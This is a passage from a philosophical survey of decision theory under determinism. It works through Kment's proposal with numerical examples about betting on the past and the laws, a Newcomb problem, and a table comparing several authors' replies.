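Kment doesn't present his theory as one about self-prediction, but its advice can depend heavily on what Ruth expects to do. If we change one number in the example, she is 99.9% confident that, if D is true, she will keep her hand down. To evaluate Bet 1, she has to assume that she can raise her hand compatibly with the past and the laws. That now leaves mostly possibilities in which D is false, where Bet 1 does well. Bet 1 is then worth about $4.00 and Bet 2 about $0.94. Raising her hand looks better the more certain she is that she will keep it down. The agent that feared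 a cosmic ray had a similar problem.

Betting on the Laws shows the same dependence. In Kment's example, there is a 60% chance that D is true and determines that the agent denies it, a 10% chance that D is true and determines that she endorses it, and a 30% chance that D is false and leaves both acts possible. Endorsing D is worth 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, and denying it is worth 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3) = 0.33. So she should deny D, although she is 70% confident of it, and Kment finds this plausible on reflection. If we change only what she expects to do if D is true, by making the first two chances 35% each, she is still 70% confident of D, but endorsing it is now worth 0.54 and denying it 0.46.

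If P(D) = p, x is her credence that she will endorse D given that D is true, and both acts are open if D is false, then endorsing D comes out better only if

p² · x(1 − x) > (1 − p)².

With p = 0.7, Kment's theory recommends endorsing D only if x lies between about 0.24 and 0.76. With p = 0.99, it recommends endorsing D for almost any value of x except 0 or 1. So the theory nearly always gives this recommendation to someone as confident of her physics as Ruth.

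The theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb problems where the agent is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Causal decision theorists will mind this consequence most. Kment admits that it leads to a sudden jump in the values of the options. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable, the agent thinks the million is as likely to be there as not, and she believes that the past gives one of her choices a probability of 0.9999 without determining it. One box is then worth $500,000 and two boxes $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past determines her choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the jump isn't surprising, because her credences about the money, conditional on each option being possible, also change suddenly.

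### The replies compared

Unless otherwise noted, the verdicts in the table are for an agent who is certain of D in Betting on the Past and 99% confident of D in Betting on the Laws.

| Reply | Betting on the Past | Betting on the Laws | Credence about one's own act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyce: no real choice if D is true | No advice, or Bet 1 if she has some doubt about D | Deny D | Ignores it, though Joyce accepts that she has one |
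| Williamson and Sandgren: states mustn't change with the act | Bet 1 | No advice on a bet about D itself | Ignores it |
| Schwarz: some combinations have no suppositional credence | Bet 1 | Endorse D | Ignores it |
| Fusco: act credences shift with the prizes | Bet 1 | Endorse D, if she holds D fixed | Requires it, although the final test may need only conditional credences |
| Dorr: the past would have been different | Bet 2 | Endorse D | Ignores it |
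| Gallow, and Williamson and Sandgren with impossible worlds: neither would have been different | Bet 1 | Endorse D | Ignores it |
| Williamson and Sandgren: rigid designators | Bet 1 | Endorse D | Ignores it here, but requires it for a bet on whether she actually bets |
| Sandgren and Williamson: leave out what the laws exclude | Bet 2 | Deny D, or endorse it with impossible worlds or rigid designators added | Ignores its value in Betting on the Past, unless it is 0 or 1 |
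| Kment: assume that the option is possible | Bet 2 | Endorse D, unless she is almost certain what she will do | Requires a credence about what she will do if D is true, unless she is certain of D |
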